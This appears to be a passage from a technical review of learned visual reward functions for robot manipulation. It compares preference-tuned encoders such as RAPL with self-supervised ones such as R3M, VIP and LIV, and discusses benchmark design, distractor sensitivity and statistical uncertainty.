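| ReCouPLe, strict | 70.7% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 43.3% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 79.3% | 90.0% |

With the training colours, all of these models chose correctly on the cube tasks at least 83% of the time. The scores far below 50% after the swap show that the models without reasons were following colour or background rather than guessing. This is direct evidence that preference labels can teach a reward model to rely on a distractor.

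Task variety accounts for part of the improvement. Training on four tasks instead of two raised the choices-only model from 16.7% to 53.3% on Pick. Splitting the embedding also helped. A baseline that used the same reasons as an extra training signal, but did not split the embedding, scored 29.0% on Pick with two tasks and 80.7% with four.

The strict method does not need a reason for every choice. Hwang and colleagues tested a version that used measurements instead of images. After the swap, it scored 82.0% on Pick with reasons for all the comparisons and 78.3% with reasons for only a quarter of them, compared with 54.0% for choices alone.

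These figures come from simulations in which the reasons given were always true. Real people may give vague reasons or mention only one of several. The baselines are direct reward models, so the results also don't show how much worse RAPL would do in the same test. The colour example suggests that RAPL would be vulnerable too, because a triplet in which only the disliked video has a different background raises the background's weight.

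### What a linear layer can and cannot change

In RAPL's colour example, each feature had its own weight. In the real encoder, the frozen part of ResNet-18 turns an image into 512 numbers that mix colour, shape and position. The linear layer can form only 32 weighted sums of those numbers, which limits what training on rankings can achieve.

The layer cannot recover information that the frozen part has lost. If two images produce the same 512 numbers, they get the same embedding whatever the layer's weights are. Training a network to tell dogs from buses in photographs does little to make it record exactly how far apart two blocks are, and averaging over patches may lose more of that information. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, enough evidently survived for RAPL to learn the preference for pushing blocks together. The information needed for a finer preference, such as a gap of a few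 millimetres, might be lost.

How much of the task response a layer can keep when it removes a distractor depends on the angle between their effects on the 512 numbers. If the effects are at right angles, the layer can remove the distractor and keep the full task response. Removing the distractor completely leaves 71% of the task response at 45 degrees, and only 17% at 10 degrees. If both effects point the same way, the layer can't remove the distractor without also removing the task response.

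Sometimes no fixed direction in feature space gives the right reward in every scene. Suppose closing a drawer raises a certain feature against a light wall and lowers it against a dark one. A direct reward that is a weighted sum of such features will be correct for one wall and reversed for the other. A network with further trainable layers could learn to use the feature differently depending on the wall.

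Training only the last layer also helps by giving the encoder far fewer ways to fit the 150 rankings through coincidences in the background. That layer has 512 × 32 = 16,384 weights, compared with about 11 million in the frozen part, though 150 rankings are few even for 16,384 weights.

Hwang and colleagues trained the whole image encoder, but this did not eliminate its sensitivity to distractors. Without reasons for the preferences, it still fell to 16.7% on Pick when the colours changed. A more flexible network could have represented size separately from colour, but the choices it learned from did not require it to.

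## Self-supervised and preference-tuned encoders on the same tasks

RAPL beat R3M by a wide margin on every task where Tian and colleagues compared them. Both encoders fed the same optimal transport reward, but they differed in more than RAPL's use of preference rankings. RAPL's training also included images of the robot, the table and the blocks, while R3M's did not. Some of the gap may therefore come from those images rather than from the preference rankings.

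### Three simulated tasks

In the grouping task, a simulated Franka arm pushes two blocks into a goal region, and the simulated person wants the blocks to travel together. The ground-truth reward is

r = −max(d₁, d₂) − ‖p₁ − p₂‖

where d₁ and d₂ are the blocks' distances from the goal and p₁ and p₂ are their positions. Suppose both blocks start 30 cm from the goal and 10 cm apart, for a reward of −40. If the arm delivers one block and leaves the other behind, the larger distance is still 30 cm, but the blocks are now about 30 cm apart and the reward falls to −60. Meanwhile, the camera image has come to look more like the finished task.

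The clutter task adds four cubes to the table and makes colour a distractor. It is also physically harder because the arm has to grasp one rectangular block and push the other with it. The third task repeats the grouping task with a Kuka arm, using rewards learned from Franka videos.

Tian and colleagues tried the optimal transport reward with five encoders besides RAPL's. Three were off the shelf: a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, R3M, and MVP, a larger network that learned from Ego4D by filling in hidden parts of images. The other two were a copy of MVP fine-tuned on images from the task and a TCC encoder trained on 500 demonstrations of it. The team also trained a reward model directly on the same 150 rankings as RAPL, without optimal transport.

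The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the ground-truth reward over 100 videos. Tian and colleagues report no correlations for TCC.

| Reward | Training on the task | Franka grouping | Franka clutter | Kuka grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 150 rankings | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward model | Same 150 rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned MVP | Images without rankings | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
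| MVP | None | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet | None | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M | None | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

A correlation always lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 100 independent videos can't be much more than 0.1. RAPL's lead over R3M is between 0.56 and 0.78, far too large to be due to chance in which videos Tian and colleagues picked. R3M's −0.17 on clutter is less certain. The reward could be slightly reversed or unrelated to what the person wants, and in either case it wouldn't be useful to a robot.

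As a reward function, R3M, which was trained on thousands of hours of captioned first-person video, did no better overall than the ImageNet encoder, which has the same architecture but was trained on labelled photographs.

The difference was larger in the trained policies. Robots trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time at grouping and 65% at clutter, roughly matching robots trained on the ground-truth reward. No baseline succeeded much more than 10% of the time on either task. With the Kuka arm, RAPL again did about as well as the ground-truth reward, while the baselines' success rates were barely above zero.

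RAPL kept its lead with fewer than the full 150 rankings. On the Franka grouping task, its success rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

Correlation was a poor guide to success. Almost no robots trained with the direct reward model succeeded at grouping, where its correlation was 0.38, while a correlation of 0.47 on the Kuka was enough for RAPL to match the ground-truth reward. To find out why, Tian and colleagues tracked the direct model's reward as a robot trained. After 350 rounds, the learned reward was high but the true success rate was still near zero, so the learning algorithm was working but maximizing a bad reward. Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in their spinning robot arm.

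### Real rankings for a cup, a fork and a bag of chips

The hardware experiments used a real person instead of a simulated one. Tian and colleagues trained a policy for each of three tasks on 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing the task. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, to hold a fork by its handle and lower it gently into a bowl, and to pick up a bag of chips by the edge without crushing it.

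Tian and colleagues adjusted each policy to make the preferred motions more likely, using the 200 synthetic rankings that RAPL produced from 20 real ones. They did the same with synthetic rankings from the other rewards. They labelled 100 rankings by hand for the comparison they call ground truth.

Each policy ran in 15 random configurations per task. In each, the robot generated 100 possible motions, sorted them into four groups and carried out the most likely. The user graded the result as good or bad. The scores below are the shares of good grades, and the last column is a simple average of the three.

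| Source of the rankings that adjusted the policy | Human rankings per task | Cup | Fork | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Labelled by hand | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Direct reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| TCC | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
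| MVP | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| R3M | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

With only 15 configurations, each score is rough. The standard error of a score p from n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a score near 0.5 gives

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.13

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.18. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since a score of 0.7 could mean either 10 or 11 good grades.

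RAPL leads R3M by 0.4 on the cup, 0.5 on the fork and 0.6 on the bag, and each lead is more than twice its standard error. Its lead over the direct model with 60 rankings is less clear. The two differ by only 0.1 on the cup and the fork, and their averages differ by 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.10. On the bag, RAPL's 0.7 is also indistinguishable from TCC's 0.6. These standard errors account only for variation from the choice of configurations. The scores would probably have varied more if Tian and colleagues had repeated each policy's adjustment from scratch several times.

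Training on R3M's synthetic rankings seems to have made the robot worse at two of the three tasks. The fork score fell from 0.2 to 0, and the bag score from 0.4 to 0.1. R3M's reward may have ranked the wrong grasp higher, but training on random rankings could also make a policy worse.

The user's preferences here concern where the gripper touches an object and how it puts the object down. Tian and colleagues did not deliberately vary the background or lighting. R3M's low scores are therefore evidence that its reward fails to reflect something relevant, but they are little evidence of how sensitive it is to distractors.

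### Explanations that the experiments rule out

A policy can fail even with a good reward if the robot can't interpret its camera images. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by giving every policy the simulator's true state. They also used the same learning algorithm throughout and changed only the reward. R3M's low success rate in simulation is therefore due to its reward.

Optimal transport can't explain the gap on its own either, since R3M, ImageNet, MVP and TCC all used it too. The ImageNet encoder is the most informative comparison because RAPL starts from the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and learns one linear layer on top. Training that layer on preference rankings raised the correlation from −0.09 to 0.59 on grouping, from −0.02 to 0.61 on clutter and from 0.12 to 0.47 on the Kuka. R3M gets more attention, but it is a less controlled comparison because its original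 training data also differs from RAPL's.

The TCC encoder is the main evidence that rankings helped more than just any training on the task would have. It was trained on 500 demonstrations of the task, but its success rate in the manipulation experiments was near zero. Tian and colleagues explain that TCC learns only how far the task has progressed. If the robot happens to push one block towards the goal, the image gets closer to the goal image and the reward rises, even though the person wanted the blocks to move together.

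Fine-tuning MVP on task images closed about two fifths of its correlation gap to RAPL on grouping, but very little of the gap on clutter and none on the Kuka. The success rate stayed low. So familiarity with the scene helps a bit, at least in the scene where colour isn't a distractor. The clutter experiment in the 2023 paper left out TCC, so fine-tuned MVP was its only encoder trained on the task without preference rankings. That is weak evidence that training without preferences can't deal with coloured blocks.

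### R3M's disadvantages

R3M was not trained on the task or designed to serve as a reward. Further training on robot video might have improved the reward considerably. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned LIV on in-domain data without preferences, its embedding distances became smoother and policies that used it as input succeeded more often, including on a real robot. Distances can be smooth without reflecting what a person wants, as TCC's failure suggests. Even so, Tian and colleagues didn't run the natural control, which would be R3M fine-tuned on the videos in RAPL's training pool without the rankings.

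Such a control would also need the pool's bad videos. RAPL's rankings covered behaviour with low, middling and high rewards, whereas TCC learned from demonstrations of the task. Training only on good behaviour gives an encoder little signal for telling good from bad. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that larger reward models give too much reward to bad behaviour because they train mostly on successes. They found that GVL, which uses a general vision-language model to judge progress, agreed better with human evaluators after they added videos of real failures to its prompt. Some of RAPL's lead over TCC may likewise come from training on both good and bad behaviour.

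The shared reward formula also somewhat favors RAPL, which trains its encoder with the same optimal transport distance that later produces the reward. R3M learned from straight-line distances between single frames, and its training didn't involve optimal transport.

Another matching rule might have suited R3M better. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, used frozen R3M embeddings with a rule that takes order into account. They score a robot's progress at time t against a demonstration as

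progress = C_t · P_t

where P_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the robot's current frame gets further from the demonstration's last frame, and C_t measures how well the robot has already passed through all the earlier frames in order. A robot with P_t at 0.9 and C_t at 0.8 scores 0.72. If it reached the same final image by skipping the middle of the task, C_t might be only 0.1, and the score would be 0.09.

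Luu and colleagues turned these scores into preference labels without human input and used them to fine-tune robot policies, which did better than policies fine-tuned by ordinary imitation. In preliminary tests, R3M also worked better for this than the ResNet50 used in the original matching method. So R3M's embedding holds usable information about some manipulation tasks. However, these tasks were different from Tian and colleagues', and progress through a demonstration is easier to measure than a person's wish to keep two blocks together.

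The simulated person gives RAPL a further advantage. It ranked the training videos using the same ground-truth reward that supplied the correct frame order for the correlations and determined which robots had succeeded. RAPL therefore trained on 150 error-free preference labels derived from the reward used to evaluate it. R3M received no information from the ground-truth reward except through the ten expert videos that every optimal transport reward used.

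This is fair in one sense, because RAPL is meant to let a person tell the robot what matters. But the simulated gap therefore measures the value of accurate information about the reward, and real people are less consistent than a formula. The hardware results are more reassuring because the rankings came from a person, with only 20 per task, and RAPL still did much better than R3M.

### Why the rankings don't explain everything

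The direct reward model used the same rankings and the same network as RAPL, but its correlations were lower on all three tasks, by 0.21, 0.35 and 0.16, and the robots using it mostly failed. This suggests that the rankings alone were not responsible for RAPL's gain.

RAPL's reward uses both rankings and the ten expert videos. ImageNet with optimal transport used the same videos but no rankings, and it failed. The direct model mostly failed with rankings but no expert videos. A useful further test would be to add the ten expert videos to the direct model's training data as clear winners.

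Doubling the direct model's data to 300 rankings helped, but it's unclear by how much. Tian and colleagues write that RAPL outperformed this version "by 75%", which must be a relative difference because RAPL's success rate was about 70%. If RAPL succeeded 1.75 times as often, the direct model's rate was about 40%. If the direct model's rate was 75% lower than RAPL's, it was about 18%, which fits better with their remark that the extra data improved performance slightly.

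Comparisons between videos can also help when they don't reflect anyone's personal preferences. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language reward model on over a million robot and human videos. Part of its training was to pick the better of two videos, using labels that needed no new human judgements. These labels ranked successes above failures, videos that matched the instruction above those that didn't, and normal videos above ones that partly ran backwards. These comparisons improved the model's ability to tell successful runs from poor ones, even when it trained only on expert demonstrations. RAPL's rankings may work partly in the same way, by giving the encoder bad behaviour to distinguish from good, whether or not the person's preferences are unusual.

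### TCN, VIP and LIV

Neither RAPL paper tests TCN, VIP or LIV. Their TCC results can't substitute for TCN results because, despite the similar names, the two methods train differently. TCC takes a frame from one video, finds the closest frame in another video of the same task, then searches the first video for the frame closest to that match. The loss rises if this search doesn't return the original frame. TCN makes no such matches between videos during training. A multi-view TCN encoder trained on the block tasks might represent the gap between the blocks, since the gap changes over time and both cameras record it, but the TCC results don't show whether it would.

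R3M's results are only a rough guide to how VIP and LIV would perform. VIP's distances to a goal are smoother than R3M's, which might make it a better reward. It would probably still have TCC's problem on the grouping task, because delivering one block looks like progress in most videos of people moving things. LIV might avoid this problem because its goal can be a sentence, and "push the blocks together" states the preference directly. It is not known whether LIV's embedding would distinguish pushing the blocks together from pushing them one at a time.

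Later work by Verghese and Atkeson tests VIP but doesn't compare it with a preference-tuned encoder. The paper's title mentions human preferences, but they learn their reward from how objects move in human videos.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses both R3M and preference labels but keeps every encoder frozen. Its method, VOTP, starts from as few as five labelled pairs of video clips and uses optimal transport to match unlabelled clips to the labelled ones. If one clip mostly matches preferred clips and another mostly matches rejected clips, the first gets the preferred label. A reward model then learns from all the labels. In this study, encoders that process whole clips generally worked better than R3M and CLIP, which process single images and so capture motion less well.

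Distractors also had little effect on VOTP's success rate. Luu and colleagues changed the lighting and textures or put moving video in the background of two Meta-World tasks, but only in the unlabelled clips. The average success rate was 77.6% without changes and between 73.6% and 81.6% with them. This suggests that a reward can tolerate distractors without encoder retraining, at least when labels are available.

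The encoder may not be the only reason for this robustness to distractors, because optimal transport tolerates a background that adds about the same cost to every match. The final reward model also took the simulator's state as input, so a distractor could affect it only by corrupting the labels. The distractor test used S3D, a video encoder, so it doesn't show how R3M would have performed.

An independent test of RAPL would be as valuable as a test of the missing encoders. The 2024 paper repeats the correlations from the 2023 paper, so the two provide only one set of simulated results, and largely the same team produced the hardware results. None of these later studies reruns the experiments, though a replication could exist elsewhere.

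RoboArena, a collection of real robot runs that human evaluators have scored from 0 to 100, would suit such a test. *Position* uses it to check how often a reward model puts two runs of a task in the same order as the evaluator. ReWiND, GVL and Dopamine, another vision-language model, matched the evaluator on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for tool use, where guessing would match on 50%. The same test could be run on R3M, VIP, LIV and RAPL, although RAPL would first need rankings for each task. The people who scored the runs had no part in training any of these four, so RAPL would lose the advantage it had with its simulated person.

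## Which benchmarks make the gap look larger or smaller

The gap between preference-tuned and self-supervised encoders varies across benchmarks. In one pushing task, it disappeared when the simulated person's preferences no longer depended on how the objects reached the goal. It also depends on the baseline, the source of the goal image, whether the test includes failures, and how researchers turn rewards into a score.

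### Progress alone, or progress with a preference

In X-Magical, Tian and colleagues compared RAPL with a TCC reward on two pushing tasks, one with the off-limits zone and one in which the simulated person wanted two objects pushed together. Robots trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 80% of the time on the first task and 60% on the second. They did about as well as robots trained on the ground-truth reward, and much better than those trained on the TCC reward.

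Tian and colleagues then repeated the grouping task without the preference for grouping, so that only progress towards the goal counted. TCC reached about the same final success rate as RAPL, although training with RAPL was more stable. The two encoders learned from similar amounts of video, with 500 demonstrations for TCC and 150 ranked triplets (at most 450 different videos) for RAPL. TCC evidently represented X-Magical images well enough to track progress, but it did not capture the preference for grouping.

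Tian and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the robot finishes the task and earns a high ground-truth reward, so removing the preference also changes what counts as a success. A robot that delivers the objects one at a time can fail the grouping version but pass the progress version.

In X-Magical, the methods differed in their rewards as well as their encoders. The TCC reward was the distance to a goal image, while RAPL used optimal transport and ten expert videos that show the preferred route. Some of RAPL's lead may come from those videos. But with the robot arm, TCC used the same optimal transport reward as RAPL and still failed, so the encoder probably accounts for much of the gap.

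Benchmarks whose tasks require only a final arrangement of objects favour self-supervised encoders. In FrankaKitchen, for example, each task is to move a kitchen object into a set position.

### What the coloured blocks add

Tian and colleagues designed the clutter task with colour as a distractor, so it seems the obvious place to measure the effect of distractors. The table shows how much higher RAPL's Spearman correlation is than each baseline's.

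| Baseline | Franka grouping | Franka clutter | Kuka grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| MVP | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned MVP | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Clutter widens the gap with R3M by 0.22, almost entirely because R3M's correlation falls by 0.20. The gaps with MVP and ImageNet narrow because their correlations are slightly higher with clutter. Testing only MVP could therefore lead someone to conclude that coloured blocks help self-supervised encoders.

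Even the widening for R3M is uncertain. It is calculated from four averages, each with a standard error of up to about 0.1, so its standard error could be as large as √4 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Adding clutter also changes much more than the colours in the scene. The extra cubes, the preference for one shape and the need to grasp a block could each lower R3M's correlation. Even with several colours on the table, much of their effect may cancel in the comparison if every block keeps its colour across the expert's videos and the robot's.

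The Kuka column is closer to a controlled comparison, since the task stays the same and the arm looks different. But the arm is only partly a distractor, and the direction of the change again depends on the baseline. The gap grows by 0.05 for R3M and shrinks by 0.33 for ImageNet. A better-controlled experiment would recolour the blocks in the same 100 videos, leave the expert videos unchanged and recompute every correlation.

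### Goal images from the same kitchen

Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 FrankaKitchen tasks, each from three cameras and with three random seeds, for a total of 108 runs per encoder. With the default planner, VIP solved about 30% of the tasks, far more than R3M, CLIP or the ImageNet encoders. When a robot learned by trial and error, with VIP providing both the reward and the policy's visual input, it succeeded 40% of the time.

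These runs varied the task, the camera and the arm's starting position. Each camera has its own goal image, so changing the camera changes both the robot's view and the goal. As long as the kitchen looks the same in both images, its cupboards and tiles should mostly cancel out when VIP compares them. Using three cameras tests how well VIP works from different viewpoints, but not what happens if someone bumps the camera after taking the goal image.

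Changing the arm's starting position is a more demanding variation. In the easy setting, the gripper starts near the object. In the hard setting, it starts above the edge of the stove whatever the task, so the arm usually has further to travel. VIP was the only encoder to make real progress in the hard setting. Ma and colleagues also measured the error in the robot's pose separately from the error in the object's position, and VIP reduced both fairly reliably. Separating these errors would be useful in other benchmarks too, because a reward that mostly tracks the arm would reduce the robot's error without reducing the object's.

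Ma and colleagues' comparison with the hand-written reward makes VIP look better. They report a high correlation from at least one camera on 8 of the 12 tasks, which could mean anywhere from 8 to 24 of the 36 task–camera pairs. A reward that works from only one of the three cameras counts the same as one that works from all three, so the figure does not show the sensitivity to viewpoint that a distractor test should reveal.

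LIV raises a different problem because its goal can be a caption, which doesn't include the background as a photograph does. Suppose the caption's embedding is (1, 0, 0), and the camera image's embedding moves from (0, 1, 3) at the start to (1, 0, 3) at the end, where the third coordinate represents wallpaper. The cosine similarity to the caption rises from 0 to 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. If the goal is instead a photograph of the finished task, (1, 0, 3), the similarity rises from 0.90 to 1. Without the wallpaper, it would rise from 0 to 1 with either goal, so the wallpaper cuts that increase to about a third with a caption and a tenth with a photograph. Results with one kind of goal are therefore a poor guide to results with the other, even when nothing in the scene moves.

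### How hard the robot searches

A planner that considers more action sequences is more likely to find one whose reward is mistakenly high. If 1% of sequences have this error, a batch of 32 contains at least one of them 28% of the time, and a batch of 256 does 92% of the time.

As Ma and colleagues gave the planner more action sequences per step in FrankaKitchen, VIP's success rate rose to 44%, while R3M and the ImageNet encoder often got worse. A benchmark with a weak planner would have shown a smaller difference between VIP and the other two.

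However, Verghese and Atkeson argued that longer practice lets a robot escape the dead ends in VIP's reward. Searching harder draws a robot more strongly to a mistaken peak in the reward, but the robot can get past a dip with more time. No one has measured how search strength affects the gap between RAPL and R3M, so it is worth reporting results at several strengths.

### A reward that follows a clock

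Imagine a reward that ignores the task and simply counts frames.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| True progress, successful run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| True progress, failed run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On the successful run, the clock has a Spearman correlation of 1. On the failed run, the robot gets halfway and then drops the object back where it started. Frames with equal progress share a rank, so the true ranks are 1.5, 3.5, 5, 3.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the average rank of 3 gives −1.5, 0.5, 2, 0.5 and −1.5 for the true ranks, and −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for the clock's. The products of these pairs add up to 3 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 − 3 = 0, so the correlation is 0.

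This reward would get a perfect score on a test that included only successes. If a tenth of the videos were failures of this kind, its average correlation would still be 0.9. This matters for self-supervised encoders because several learn from the order of frames in videos of people completing tasks. The patch of sunlight crosses the floor at a steady pace, so its position tracks elapsed time, and a benchmark without failures can't detect an encoder that follows it.

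Artificial failures expose only some of the rewards that track elapsed time instead of the task. ReWiND learns from demonstration videos played partly in reverse, where progress resembles that of the failed run above. This exposes a model that counts frames. But reversing the video also reverses the change in sunlight, so a reward that follows the sunlight would still match progress perfectly. In a real failure, the sunlight keeps changing as usual after the robot drops the object, so that reward would no longer match progress.

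Repeating frames has the same limitation, because a duplicated frame freezes the whole scene, including any distractor in it. When *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* duplicated frames in expert videos, DiTaR's reward fell by 21% to 26%, as it should when progress stalls, while VIPER's rose by 5% to 7%.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) give a quantitative example of how much the choice of videos matters. They trained a small network to predict rewards from a frozen image encoder's features, using pairs of simulator images with known rewards. They then tested it on closing a drawer, a task it had not been trained on. They scored it with Kendall's τ, which for data without ties is the share of frame pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

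The same reward on the same task looks good or useless depending on the test videos. On expert runs τ was 0.72, meaning the model put about 86% of frame pairs in the right order. Across expert and random runs together τ was 0.47, which implies an average of about 0.22 on the random runs alone if the two kinds count equally. When Krack and colleagues also compared frames from different runs, the model picked the better frame 51% of the time, barely above guessing.

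Part of that drop occurs because the simulator's reward for closing the drawer is almost always zero in random runs, which leaves little order to recover. On its training tasks, the model correctly ranked more than 80% of pairs whose normalised true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. Krack and colleagues grouped these pairs by the size of the true difference, which avoids lowering a reward function's score for failing to order frames that are practically equal.

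Using time as the ground truth can also penalize an accurate reward. In one expert run, the arm moves away from the drawer before closing it, and the predicted reward falls and then peaks at the end. A benchmark that expects every later frame to score higher would count that dip as an error.

### What the newer reward benchmarks test

The OpenGVL leaderboard scores models by how well their estimates follow the order of frames in expert videos, so a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) object in *RoboReward* that the leaderboard has only six tasks and no failures. They built a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes from 14 types of robot, including both successes and failures. People checked the scores, which run from 1 to 5.

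Most existing robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failure examples from them. They kept some videos unchanged but replaced the instruction with one the robot had not carried out, or had only nearly carried out. They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished.

The swapped instructions reveal any model whose score doesn't depend on the task, because the video stays the same while the correct score changes. A distractor test instead changes the picture and keeps the task the same. The shortened videos are less useful for testing distractor sensitivity, since cutting a video halfway through also cuts off any change in sunlight there. The benchmark also includes RoboArena episodes, in which robots attempted the tasks themselves and sometimes failed.

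Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models as judges of whole episodes in RoboReward. They note that ReWiND's evaluation did not cover modern vision-language models or a diverse set of real robots. Neither finding shows how R3M or VIP would perform on RoboReward's episodes. Testing them would require a goal image for each instruction, including the swapped ones, and a way to convert embedding distances to a scale of 1 to 5.

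RoboReward includes a useful variety of cameras, but it doesn't isolate the camera's effect. Some episodes are filmed from the robot's own viewpoint and others from outside it. The robots and tasks also differ between these groups, so the camera may not be why a model does worse on one of them.

The benchmark's main metric is the average absolute difference between the predicted and correct scores. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answers 3 would be off by (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 1.2 on average. If every episode were a complete success, a model that always answers 5 would be off by 0. So this metric, too, is only useful if the benchmark includes enough failures.

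Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83, across three simulated tasks, between a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes and how well robots learned from it. That is encouraging for testing rewards without training robots, but it doesn't contradict Tien and colleagues, whose accurate reward models trained a robot arm to spin. Lee and colleagues' robots started from policies already trained on demonstrations, which probably kept them near behaviour that the reward models had seen. A robot that learns from scratch has more opportunity to find behaviour that the reward model scores incorrectly.

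### Floors and ceilings in success rates

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they can hide large differences between rewards. R3M's success rate on the grouping task was already so low without clutter that it could barely fall further, even if clutter made the reward worse. RAPL's success rate fell slightly with clutter, so the gap in success rates may have narrowed even though the gap in correlation grew.

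The difficulty of the movements also matters. RAPL's success at grouping objects in X-Magical rose from about 60% to 80% when Tian and colleagues replaced the short stick that pushes the objects with a longer one. The encoder was the same, but the longer stick keeps two objects together more easily.

Both limits appear in VIP's real-robot trials. For each encoder, Ma and colleagues compared plain imitation of about 20 demonstrations with reward-weighted regression, making ten attempts per task.

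| Task | VIP, plain imitation | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, plain imitation | R3M, weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place melon | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

On the drawer, the reward added 70 points for R3M and 50 for VIP. VIP started at 50% and could gain no more than 50 points, so the difference doesn't show that R3M's reward was better. With the melon and the towel, R3M's reward added nothing. The reward may have been useless, or the policy may have been unable to do the task with R3M's encoding as its input, whatever the reward. A comparison of the rewards alone would need to give both policies the same input, as in the RAPL simulations.

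In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that low starting scores limited how far some encoders could fall when distractors were added. They trained robot policies on top of frozen encoders, then put a red book and a colourful toy tower on the table. The average over three tasks fell from 81% to 53% for their own encoder, CAIP, from 36% to 28% for the vision encoder of Qwen3.5, and from 52% to 10% for MVP. Qwen3.5's encoder lost the least, but they note that its score also had less room to fall. On the lamp-switching task, MVP dropped 8 points, from 8% to 0%, while CAIP dropped 42 points and still scored higher.

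In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the encoder supplied the policy's view of the scene, so these figures don't test it as a reward function. That includes MVP's drop from 94% to 12.5% at dispensing soap, even though MVP also appears in the RAPL comparison. A policy can fail because an unfamiliar book puts its input outside the range it learned from, even if the distance to a goal image barely changes. It can also succeed with an encoder whose distances make a poor reward.

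### Percentage change

The DiTaR tests avoided this problem by measuring how much a reward changes when only the camera or the lighting changes. However, they expressed this change as a percentage of the original reward, which can mislead in several ways.

A constant reward changes by 0% under any distractor, so it would beat every other model on a benchmark that measures only that change. A second test, such as the shuffled frames in the DiTaR paper, is therefore necessary.

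Percentage changes also become very large when the original average is close to zero. A camera shift that adds 0.03 to the reward is a 3% change if the average reward is 1.00, but a 300% change if the average is 0.01. Goal-distance rewards are especially prone to this because they are based on the change in distance at each step. A robot that closes a distance of 4 over 400 frames receives an average reward of 0.01 per frame. The 314% change in VIPER's reward under a camera zoom may therefore partly reflect a small original average.

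Adding a constant to every reward changes the percentage too. A shift from 2 to 3 is 50%, but adding 10 to both rewards makes it 12 to 13, or 8%. In episodes of fixed length, the constant doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

The average reward can also stay the same while the reward becomes useless. If a distractor turns the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the mean stays at 3, a change of 0%, but the Spearman correlation between the two sequences is −1.

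A better scale is the difference that the task itself makes:

distractor ratio = |change in reward caused by the distractor| / |reward for a success − reward for a near miss|

Suppose one model gives a success a reward of 10 and a near miss 2, and a new camera angle shifts its reward by 1. Another model gives them 0.01 and −0.03, with a shift of 0.005. The shift is 10% of the success reward for the first model and 50% for the second, but the distractor ratio, which divides the shift by the gap between success and near miss, is 0.125 for both. Adding a constant to the rewards or changing their units doesn't affect this ratio. For the constant reward, the ratio is 0/0, which is appropriate because there is nothing to measure. A benchmark should compute the shift frame by frame and also report the correlation, to catch reversals like the one above.

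### The choices side by side

| Design choice | Likely effect on the gap between preference-tuned and self-supervised encoders | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The person cares about the route or about grouping | Larger | RAPL and TCC in X-Magical |
| Only the final state counts | Smaller, possibly none | RAPL and TCC in X-Magical |
| More objects and colours on the table | Larger for R3M, smaller for MVP and ImageNet | RAPL correlations |
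| Goal image from the same scene and camera | Smaller if the gap comes from distractors | Cancellation of shared features |
| Results from the best camera only | Smaller if encoders differ in sensitivity to viewpoint | Arithmetic on VIP's kitchen results |
| A more thorough search for reward | Unknown; larger between VIP and R3M | VIP's planner |
| Successful videos only | Smaller | Clock example |
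| Success rates near 0% or 100% | Hidden | RAPL and VIP trials |
| Percentage change in reward | Either direction | Arithmetic |
| Task videos for the preference-tuned encoder only | Larger | Part of the gap closes when MVP sees task images |

### A test that separates the causes

A fairer benchmark would vary distractors and preferences independently, for example in a simulated pushing task. In one version of the task the person wants only progress, and in the other they also want the objects to stay together. In half of the tests of each version, the goal or expert videos match the robot's scene, and in the other half the background, lighting and block colours differ. The simulator can render each recorded run under both conditions, so the motion stays the same and only the appearance changes.

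The recordings should include successes that respect the preference, successes that violate it, near misses and plain failures. Some should have a light that drifts steadily across the table, even when the robot drops something.

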